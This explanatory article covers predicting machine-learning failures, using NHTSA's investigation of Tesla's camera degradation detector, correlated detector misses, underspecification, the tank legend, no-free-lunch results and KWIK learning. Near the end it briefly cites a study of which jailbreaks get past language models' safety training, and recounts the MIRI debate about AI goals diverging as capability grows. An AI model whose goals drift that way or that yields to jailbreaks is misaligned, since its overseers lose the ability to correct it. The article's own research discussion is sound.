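# Predicting when a machine learning model will fail

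## Detecting a danger and predicting when detection will fail

Failure prediction in machine learning is the attempt to say in advance how often a learned model will fail, on which inputs, and in what circumstances. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from rules written by a person. Companies and public bodies use learned models to recognise hazards, meaning situations that can lead to harm if the system does not respond correctly, such as a stopped car in the lane ahead or an early tumour on a scan. Even when a model recognises nearly all hazards, its developers may be unable to say which one it will miss next, because no programmer wrote the rule it follows and so no one can look up the exceptions.

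A common remedy is to add a detector, which is a model or component that raises an alarm when a hazard or a likely error is present. Detectors also make errors. They can fail to raise an alarm when they should (a miss, or false negative) or raise one when nothing is wrong (a false alarm, or false positive). US regulators are now investigating a detector of this kind in several million cars, and their filings give an unusually detailed public record of a detector that may not have worked when drivers needed it.

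### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into it in October 2024, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then developed a "degradation detection system" to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla sent the system to existing cars as a software update and installed it in new ones.

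By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the detector did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings where the detector did not detect a degraded state or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

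Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that this could have led to under-reporting.

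On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The opening notice, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents for analysis. The agency is now concerned about the updated detector as well as the original. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

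In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asked Tesla to describe any reduced visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. In another, it asked for counts of true alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct decisions not to raise one, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the datasets that Tesla used to train and test two versions of its visibility failsafe. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24, though not for these two. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closure, and Tesla's answers were not public.

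These filings do not show how often the detector fails, because a timely warning that lets the driver take over leaves no crash report. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would provide a rough denominator, but the number of times that cars met blinding glare or thick dust with FSD engaged would be more useful. Counting those times would require a reliable way to recognise them in the recordings, which is close to the capability under investigation.

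### Recognising a hazard and forecasting a miss

Recognising a hazard is easy to confuse with forecasting that a model will miss it. A model recognises a hazard when, for example, it finds the car in an image. Forecasting a miss means predicting, before the outcome is known, that this model will not find the car in an image like that one. Knowledge of the road is not enough to make the forecast, because the forecast is about the model. An engineer may know what a lorry looks like against a low sun and still have no idea how a particular network responds to the picture.

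Forecasts can also cover different lengths of time. A detector in a moving car forecasts seconds ahead, which is useful only if the driver still has time to act. A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs a forecast that holds for months, on roads and in weather that the test cars may never have encountered.

A good argument for detectors is that recognising that a picture is unusable can be much easier than recognising what is in it. Glare that hides a car may also leave a large patch of the image pure white, which a fairly simple program can find without knowing what lies behind it. Many warning methods depend on this difference in difficulty, including out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. The argument is weaker when the damage is subtle. Thin dust may lower the contrast just enough to hide a grey car on a grey road and still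 leave an image that looks ordinary by most measures. The detector's task may then be nearly as hard as that of the model it monitors.

### Failure regions, failure rates and shifts

A little notation makes the difference between the two tasks exact. Write *x* for an input, such as a few seconds of camera footage, and L(*x*) for the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is on that input. Choose a threshold *t* above which the output counts as wrong or harmful. The failure region is then the set of all inputs whose loss exceeds the threshold:

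F = { *x* : L(*x*) > *t* }

The failure rate is the probability that an input from actual use lies in that set:

failure rate = P(*x* ∈ F), with *x* drawn from the inputs that the model meets in use

A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause or description, such as "loses the car ahead in low sun". It usually corresponds to one part of the region F, which may contain many such parts, including some that nobody has described yet.

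The choice of loss and threshold can determine whether a detector counts as successful. Suppose a driver needs four seconds to take over, and an alert sounds one second before impact. The detector succeeded if the criterion is only that an alert sounds, but failed if the driver must also have time to respond. NHTSA uses the stricter standard. It alleges that Tesla's system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver "appropriately", and it has asked Tesla for the intervals between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the disengagement.

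Let A be the inputs on which the detector's alarm sounds in time. The misses are the inputs in F but outside A, and the false alarms are those in A but outside F. For a perfect detector, A and F would be the same set, so anyone who built one would have a complete description of where the model fails. Real detectors usually produce a score and compare it with a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff enlarges A, which catches more failures but also produces more alarms on clear roads. Drivers dislike cars that brake for no reason, so engineers face commercial pressure to raise the cutoff. NHTSA has asked Tesla which updates reduced false braking related to visibility, and what changes in missed detections Tesla observed as a result.

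A model's failure rate depends on its failure region (the set of inputs on which it fails) and on the mix of inputs it receives. Either can change without the other. The mix a model learned from is its training distribution, and the mix it receives in use is its deployment distribution. Any difference between these distributions is called a distribution shift.

Suppose engineers test a car's hazard-detection model on 10,000 hazards, 100 of which occur in strong glare. The model misses 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 9,900, so its overall miss rate is 1%. A customer then drives the car west every evening, on a commute where a tenth of all hazards occur in glare. Out of 10,000 hazards on that commute, the model would miss about 500 of the 1,000 in glare and about 45 of the rest. The model and its failure region are unchanged, but the miss rate rises to roughly 5.5% because more of the hazards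 fall in that region.

The failure region can also move. It moves when the correct answer changes, as when a city gives a familiar road marking a new meaning, and whenever developers change the model. A new version may fail less often overall but still fail on inputs that the old one handled, which software engineers call a regression. Tesla frequently uses "regression" as a metric in its internal documents on the detector, and NHTSA has asked for the exact definition used in those documents. A developer who managed to map one version's failure region would need to check the map again after each update.

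*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) divides the causes of failure into a lack of reliability and a lack of robustness. In engineering, reliability usually means how consistently a system works under the conditions it was designed for, and robustness means how well it works when conditions differ from those. Both matter in the example above. The model is unreliable in glare, where it misses half the cases even in its own test, but glare is too rare in the test to lower the overall score much. The westward commute also differs from the test conditions, because glare is much more common there.

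### How often, on which inputs, and in what kinds of situation

"When will the model fail?" can therefore mean three things. It can mean how often the model fails (the failure rate). It can mean which inputs the model fails on, and answering that requires judging whether each *x* lies in F. Or it can mean what kinds of situation the model fails in, and answering that requires describing the failure modes in words a person can act on.

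The kind of prediction needed depends on its use. The failure rate alone is very useful to an insurer setting a premium. Deciding whether a car should hand control to its driver requires a judgement about the current footage, and an average over a year of driving helps little. Engineers who want to repair the model, or to write its operational design domain (the conditions under which an automated system is meant to operate), need descriptions of the situations in which it fails.

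An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. Tesla understood by 2021 that poor visibility could degrade its cameras, since it built a system to detect this. It had correctly identified a failure mode, but it apparently lacked a dependable way to tell which particular stretches of glare or dust would defeat the cameras, and the nine crashes happened in stretches that the system didn't catch. Conversely, a monitoring program may correctly flag many individual failures without anyone being able to say what they have in common.

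Knowledge of individual inputs is the most powerful of the three. A developer who could decide whether any given input lies in F could find the failure rate by collecting a sample from actual use and counting the members of F. The developer could also sort those failures into groups and look for descriptions of them. Nobody could work out which inputs are in F from the failure rate alone.

This is why a high test score is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a model misses 100 of 10,000 test hazards. The estimated miss rate is 1%, and the usual 95% margin for sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points either way. That margin assumes that drivers will meet the same mix of hazards as the test. If the mix is different, the margin doesn't limit how far the true miss rate can be from 1%. The score also hides where the misses occur. A model whose misses are spread evenly across all conditions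 and a model that misses half of the hazards in glare can both score 99%. The two may even have learned from the same data, a situation that researchers call underspecification.

Developers study the 100 failures in the test, which are known members of F. To predict the next failure, they have to guess what the known ones share, and the guess may be wrong. Ten failures at sunset could be due to the angle of the sun, long shadows, or heavier traffic at that hour. Each explanation implies a different set of future failures.

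Enough driving experience might make such guesses unnecessary. NHTSA's letter quotes a Tesla post which notes that the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA has asked whether that is accurate. A large fleet does meet rare situations sooner than a small one, and its owner can train on them, but only if the cars record the situation and someone or something recognises it as a failure and labels it correctly. Tesla's own account of its data and labelling limitations suggests that recognising and labelling failures is not automatic even for crashes, which are the most conspicuous kind, and near misses in fog are presumably harder to find.

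### When a model and its detector miss together

Suppose that a model misses 1% of hazards and that its detector, which should then alert the driver, also misses 1%. Together they miss 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000 hazards, only if their misses are independent, meaning that the detector is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the model has missed it.

Glare can break this assumption because it reaches the model and the detector through the same cameras. If glare blinds both to one hazard in every 200, and each misses about 0.5% of the remaining hazards for unrelated reasons, each still misses 1% of hazards in total. But both now miss the same hazard in about 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

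| Out of 1,000,000 hazards | Independent misses | Glare blinds both |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Detector misses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both miss | 100 | about 5,000 |
| Share of the model's misses that the detector catches | 99% | about 50% |

The first two rows are identical in both columns, so if one team tested only the model and another tested only the detector, they could not tell from their scores which column described their car. To find out, they would need to run both components on the same hazards and count the joint misses. The joint rate can lie anywhere between zero, when the detector catches everything the model misses, and 1%, when it catches none of it.

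Even a joint test can underestimate the risk if it leaves out the common cause. Suppose all the test drives took place on overcast days. The model and the detector would each miss about 0.5% of hazards, independently, so the joint rate would be about 1 in 40,000. On sunny roads the true rate is about 1 in 200, roughly 200 times higher, so even an honest, careful team with correct calculations could publish a figure that is far too low.

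The additional crashes in Tesla's responses follow the pattern in the right-hand column. FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, and the detector gave a late alert or none. We cannot tell from these crashes how strongly the two kinds of miss are linked in normal driving, because a crash is more likely when both occur. But a shared cause is physically plausible, and Tesla is better placed than anyone else to make the count that would settle the question.

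### A detector for the detector

If the detector sometimes misses hazards, engineers could add another to monitor it. This may well help, because a hazard would then go unnoticed only if all three components missed it, which can't happen more often than two of them missing it. If each component independently missed 1% of hazards, the share that goes unnoticed would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

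If the new detector depends on the same cameras, glare blinds it along with the others, and about 5,000 hazards in every million still pass all three. Adding a fourth and a fifth camera-based detector wouldn't reduce that number, but each would add false alarms on clear roads. The developer also has to find out how often the new detector fails, on which inputs and in what kinds of situation, which are the same questions that applied to the original model.

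The driver is the final check in Tesla's cars. It helps that a person differs from a camera, but the two are not independent detectors. Low sun dazzles both, and a driver who relies on alerts will tend to miss what the alerts miss. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency has also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

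A sensor that works on a different physical principle is less likely to miss the same things as the cameras. Radar does not depend on visible light, so glare does not blind it, but it has other weaknesses, such as difficulty telling stopped cars from roadside objects. Tesla's earlier submissions to NHTSA included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for everything connected with it. NHTSA has not said that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Whether it would have depends on how often radar and cameras fail together in glare, fog and dust, and the only way to find out is to measure them together in those conditions.

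## Why training data leave behaviour on new inputs undetermined

A model can fail on a clear image as well as on one obscured by glare. Its developers choose its training examples and test it on more examples of the same kind. Usually many rules fit those examples equally well, but the rules can give different outputs on other kinds of input, so the model's output there depends on which rule it happened to learn. The developers did not choose among those rules and may not know that there was more than one.

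### The tank example

The Arbital article *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a well-known story in which researchers trained a neural network to detect enemy tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine.

The story is probably apocryphal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, found no primary source and many contradictions. In some versions the tanks were photographed under cloud, and in others the photos differed in the time of day or in how a laboratory developed the film. The story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin at a conference in the 1960s. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fredkin recalls pointing out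 after a talk on tank detection that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. The urban legend essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger and that real cases make better warnings. The story is still a convenient example for counting rules, whether or not the events happened.

If each photograph is described only by whether it contains a tank and whether the sun is shining, there are four kinds of photograph. The training data contain only sunny photographs with a tank, labelled "yes", and cloudy photographs without one, labelled "no". A rule must label each of the four kinds "yes" or "no". The training data determine two of those labels and leave the other two open, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the data.

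| Photograph | Label in training | "Tank" rule | "Sunshine" rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, cloudy | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tank, cloudy | none | yes | no | no | yes |
| No tank, sunny | none | no | yes | no | yes |

An ordinary test would not distinguish the four rules. Developers usually set aside part of their data at random before training and test the model on it afterwards. Here, the photographs set aside would also be either sunny with a tank or cloudy without one, so all four rules would score 100%. If an army then used the model on cloudy days, the "tank" and "either" rules would find every tank, while the "sunshine" and "both" rules would miss every one.

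The same count works for any number of features. With *n* yes/no features there are 2^*n* possible inputs. Each can have either of two outputs, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. Every distinct input in the training data fixes one output and halves the number of rules that still fit. After *m* distinct inputs, the number left is

2^(2^*n* − *m*)

For the tanks, *n* and *m* are both 2, so 2^2 = 4 rules fit the training data. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs. A million different examples would cover less than 0.1% of them and leave 2^1,072,741,824 rules that fit. On any input outside the training data, exactly half of these rules give "yes" and half give "no", so a vote among them would tie and could not predict the right answer.

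### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 generalises this observation to all learning methods. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises it, every method averages 50% accuracy on inputs outside the training data, taken over all possible yes/no problems.

In the tank example, a method that always picks the "tank" rule gets both unseen kinds of photograph right if that rule is correct, both wrong if "sunshine" is correct, and one right if "both" or "either" is correct. Averaged across the four rules, it gets one of the two right. Always picking "sunshine" or tossing a coin would give the same average.

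The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern, so it does not imply that all methods work equally well in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem is not an argument for this weighting. It does imply that nobody can justify a learning method without some assumption about which problems will come up. Assuming that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough, because the distribution must also suit the method.

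Cross-validation means fitting several methods to part of the data, testing them on the rest, and choosing the one with the lowest error, while anti-cross-validation means choosing the one with the highest. Wolpert points out that, over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert doesn't recommend it. But developers who trust tests on held-out data rely on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has formalised.

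One candidate assumption is that the world favours simple rules. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued for a universal bias towards simplicity, under which a method could succeed on all problems with compressible structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. Wolpert replies that such work assumes a particular distribution of problems and so does not refute the theorem. This disagreement has limited bearing on predicting failures. Even if simple rules are right most of the time, a rule that detects sunshine is at least as simple as one that detects tanks, so a preference for simplicity would not prevent a model from learning to detect sunshine.

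### How inductive bias selects a rule

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it produce one rule that fits the training data rather than another. This bias comes from the network's structure, the training procedure and many smaller choices, some of which developers make for convenience.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs formed by seven yes/no features. There were 2^64 rules, or about 18 billion billion, that fit the training data. A learner that picked among these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Ordinary networks did far better, provided the correct rule was simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten the list of its outputs.

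The researchers then weakened the bias towards simple rules by widening the spread of the random initial weights. The altered networks still fitted all 64 training examples, but they made many more errors on new inputs when the correct rule was simple. When the correct rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. In the networks with the stronger bias, the rule training most often produced was typically simpler than the correct one. Average brightness is a much simpler property of a photograph than the outline of a tank, so a bias that helps on most problems could cause the mistake in the story.

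*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A network could therefore tell the pictures apart by shape, number of white pixels, or position. A standard fully connected network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network trained on the same data could not have used position, because its design makes it detect the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

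The paper also gives examples of shortcuts learned from real data. Some networks recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data alone will remove such shortcuts, because a large dataset can contain the same systematic coincidences as a small one.

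Variety in the training data may still help, even when the coincidence remains. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a close text counterpart of the tank problem. In some of the training sets, each word always had the same role, so a model could learn either a general rule about roles or associations with particular words. When the roles were then reversed, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded. The rule and the associations both fitted the training data in both cases, but the larger vocabulary presumably made the associations harder to learn than the rule.

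### Models that match on ordinary tests and differ elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models trained in the same way often have different defects, so shortcuts do not come only from the data and the design of the network. The paper calls a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary tests. It distinguishes this from cases in which a shortcut improves the ordinary score. For example, a skin-cancer model may rely on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink is informative in the training data, so a model that ignored it would score lower. In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut would score just as well, but nothing in the training process selects it.

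D'Amour and colleagues show that the problem can arise without a neural network, using a standard epidemic model in which β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so case counts can determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both a β of 0.3 with a ten-day infectious period and a β of 0.7 with a two-day one. At the peak, about 30% of the population would be infectious in the ten-day case and under 5% in the two-day case. The forecast a fitting program returns depends on the starting values of its search.

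For their main experiments, the researchers trained the same model many times and changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting models scored nearly equally on an ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. In one study they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model called BiT, all from the same pretrained starting point. The stress tests included heavily corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

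| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7 points) | 51.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
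| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little or no indication of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Every copy also lost a great deal of accuracy on pixelated images, and the average loss was far larger than the differences between copies. Much of the failure was therefore common to all 50 copies rather than due to the seed, and retraining would not have revealed it.

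Models meant for practical use have also scored alike on ordinary tests but behaved differently on new inputs. Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease had similar scores on an ordinary test, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two versions that expressed nearly the same confidence on images from the familiar cameras differed markedly in confidence on images from the new one. The evidence from skin-condition models was weaker, because most of the variation between skin types could have been sampling noise and only one type showed some evidence of a systematic difference. Versions of Google's language model BERT that were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings differed widely in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between their similarity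 scores and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Differences in test scores between seeds can also be due to chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths and split the test images into two halves. After full training, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so choosing the seed with the highest score on ordinary test data is nearly useless. Jordan did find large, genuine differences between seeds when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, which supports the conclusion of D'Amour and colleagues.

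Later work on language models suggests that the seed matters much more for some behaviours than for others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models gave to the next piece of text. The models first grew more alike and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became similar again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), results on most grammar tests were stable across three seeds, and the few unstable results tended to occur where accuracy was low.

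*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2020 study. It found that, in 150 small language models, which harmful requests got past the safety training depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on the data. Repeating the full training of a leading commercial model dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so direct evidence at that scale is hard to get.

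Underspecification also complicates comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations based on medical-imaging studies to show that variation between seeds means developers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another. A hospital buys a single trained model, which may perform differently from the average of the models the same process could have produced.

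### Making a system notice the ambiguity

A person looking at the tank photographs might notice that they fit several ideas and ask which one the trainer meant. The Arbital article proposes that learning systems should also notice and ask about such cases, which it calls "inductive ambiguities". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made this the first of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted a classifier that could recognise that its data contained no enemy tanks under cloud and ask about them, without asking about everything else.

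Many existing methods let a program ask a person to label chosen examples, but an Arbital article explains why this may not be enough. A program that has learned to identify tanks by brightness might ask about patterns of intermediate brightness to find the exact cutoff. The person, seeing no tanks, would answer "no" each time, and the program would then count only very bright images as tanks. This would refine the wrong rule, and exposing the mistake would require considering a different one. The article suggests, among other things, blocking the concept a program has learned and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

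One commenter on the article questions whether this is a learning problem. A moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would answer about a cloudy tank, so the difficulty might be getting it to ask. The reply is that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on having solved that problem. The objection is stronger for today's language models, which have learned a lot about what people usually mean, than for an image classifier trained only on labelled photographs.

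Sampling several outputs from a language model does not reliably reveal that its instructions are ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions that allowed more than one reading because details were missing, and sampled ten programs for each. In MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model.

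### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes KWIK learners, which can handle ambiguous inputs by answering "I don't know" and then receiving the correct label. Every other answer they give must be accurate. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a list of candidate rules and predicts a label only when all the remaining rules agree.

For the tank problem, the list after training contains the rules "tank", "sunshine", "both" and "either". The learner then receives a photograph of a tank under cloud. "Tank" and "either" give "yes", while "sunshine" and "both" give "no", so the learner requests a label. A person labels the photograph "yes", and the learner deletes "sunshine" and "both". The next photograph shows a sunny field with no tank. "Tank" gives "no" and "either" gives "yes", so the learner requests another label. The person labels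 this photograph "no", and the learner deletes "either". Only "tank" is left, so the learner needs no more labels.

The guarantee follows in a few steps:

1. Assume that the true rule is on the list at the start and that every label is correct.
2. The learner deletes a rule only when it contradicts a label. The true rule never does, so it stays on the list.
3. When all the surviving rules give the same output, that output must also be the true rule's output, so the answer is correct.
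4. The learner asks only when rules disagree, so each label removes at least one rule. A list of |*H*| rules can therefore lead to at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

This argument holds wherever the inputs come from. The learner would make no errors even if an opponent chose every photograph. A good score on an ordinary test does not rule out errors on photographs chosen that way.

The guarantee disappears if the true rule is missing from the list. Suppose the designers listed only "tank" and "sunshine", but the correct rule is "both", because the army wants only photographs clear enough to identify a tank. When the learner receives a photograph of a tank under cloud, the two rules give different answers, and a person labels it "no". The learner deletes "tank" and keeps "sunshine", so it labels every sunny, empty field "yes". With only one rule left, it never requests another label, which could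 expose the error. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar problem for methods that keep probabilities over rules, which work only if the designers have included the right variables, such as one for how much light levels matter. Designers who did not think of a hazard have probably left out the variable that describes it.

A longer list makes such an omission less likely but increases the number of queries. If the list contains every possible rule, the rules that fit the data split evenly on each new input, as the earlier count showed. The learner then makes no errors, but it does not generalise, because it has to query every input it has not already seen, up to 2^*n* times.

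Knowing the form of a rule can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner must ask to identify it. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with 20 regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever present unless a particular peacemaker is also there. There are more than a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 questions. For an exact linear rule with *d* unknown weights, it needs at most *d* questions, even though there are infinitely many such rules.

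Some sets of rules look simple but can require a KWIK learner to ask very many questions. One example is the set of conjunctions, which are rules such as "yes if features 3, 8 and 20 are all present". A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will learn any conjunction drawn from *n* features after at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to ask on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. With 60 features, that means at most 61 mistakes compared with about a billion questions. The KWIK learner may need so many because each "no" shows only that at least one of the missing features is necessary, not which one.

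Even more labels are needed when they are unreliable. Estimating the probability of "yes" for a single kind of input to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 738 labels under the bound given by Li and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules, and that a version that allows for the true rule being missing from the set could need exponentially many labels even for linear rules. *Ambiguity Detection* later proposed penalising a classifier for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to a known category, so that "unknown" becomes the default. It acknowledges that sampling the space of possible images well enough to measure that share is intractable.

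Developers can approximate a list of candidate rules by training several models and checking where they disagree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of equally good models could closely reproduce the level of disagreement among about two million, which makes the method practical for some tasks. Such groups of models, called ensembles, are a common source of warning signals. The KWIK guarantee does not apply to them, because models with the same inductive bias may all leave out the true rule. If the bias towards brightness is strong enough, 50 networks trained on the tank photographs will all learn "sunshine" and will all classify a photograph of a tank under cloud as containing no tank.

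## Whether a better understanding of learning would make failures predictable

The 50 networks that all learn "sunshine" share an inductive bias that nobody deliberately gave them. If researchers understood that bias well enough, they could in principle predict which rule a network would learn, and therefore where it would fail, before training it. Researchers disagree about how much this understanding would help and whether engineers can manage without it.

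### The 2017 debate over "highly reliable agent design"

MIRI, the non-profit behind the 2016 agenda on inductive ambiguities, also ran a more theoretical programme called "highly reliable agent design". It aimed to describe from first principles how a system should reason and make decisions, including how it should generalise from examples. Rice and Manheim (2022) call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed it in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey's version of MIRI's case runs roughly as follows:

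1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to lead to catastrophe.

In Dewey's reading, the argument is persuasive because of "unknown unknowns", meaning problems that designers would not think to look for. The argument does not depend on any particular failure.

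Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, called this a decent summary but corrected two parts of it. First, Soares did not expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe, because a flawed system would most likely not work at all or be so visibly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. Soares saw the danger in small early choices that make a system very hard to correct later, and compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which still causes security holes. Second, Soares gave less weight to unknown unknowns, because MIRI often worked on kinds of failure that it considered easy to foresee. A later comment from MIRI's side gave the example of a system whose goal may match the intended one while the system is weak but diverge from it as the system becomes more capable. This is a prediction about a kind of failure, not about which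 inputs will cause a given system to fail.

Dewey doubted that the theory would apply to the systems people actually build, and knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He put the chance that a mature version would significantly help at about 20% if little other safety research was done, and about 10% otherwise. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to act conservatively. A conservative system would check with a person when it detected that a situation was unfamiliar or that it had little confidence people would approve. Dewey thought this was not vastly harder than what machine learning could already do. He also thought that if the lack of a theory did cause unforeseen failures, some would probably appear early, in weaker systems, but accepted that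 others might not.

Paul Christiano, whose proposals had shaped Dewey's view, questioned whether theory would avoid the problem. He said that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning, has reliability problems analogous to those of ordinary machine learning. The method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight, and no computer could run it in full.

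Solomonoff induction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In the case of the tank photographs, if a program that tests for brightness is 20 bits shorter than one that recognises tanks, it starts with about a million times the weight. Both programs fit the photographs perfectly, so more photographs of the same kind would never change that ratio.

Christiano suggested that researchers could either find ways to look inside previously opaque hypotheses, or learn what makes some hypotheses generalise catastrophically and exclude those. Either approach might also work for neural networks. Another commenter replied that the flaws in Solomonoff induction show it is the wrong ideal, so researchers should replace it instead of patching it.

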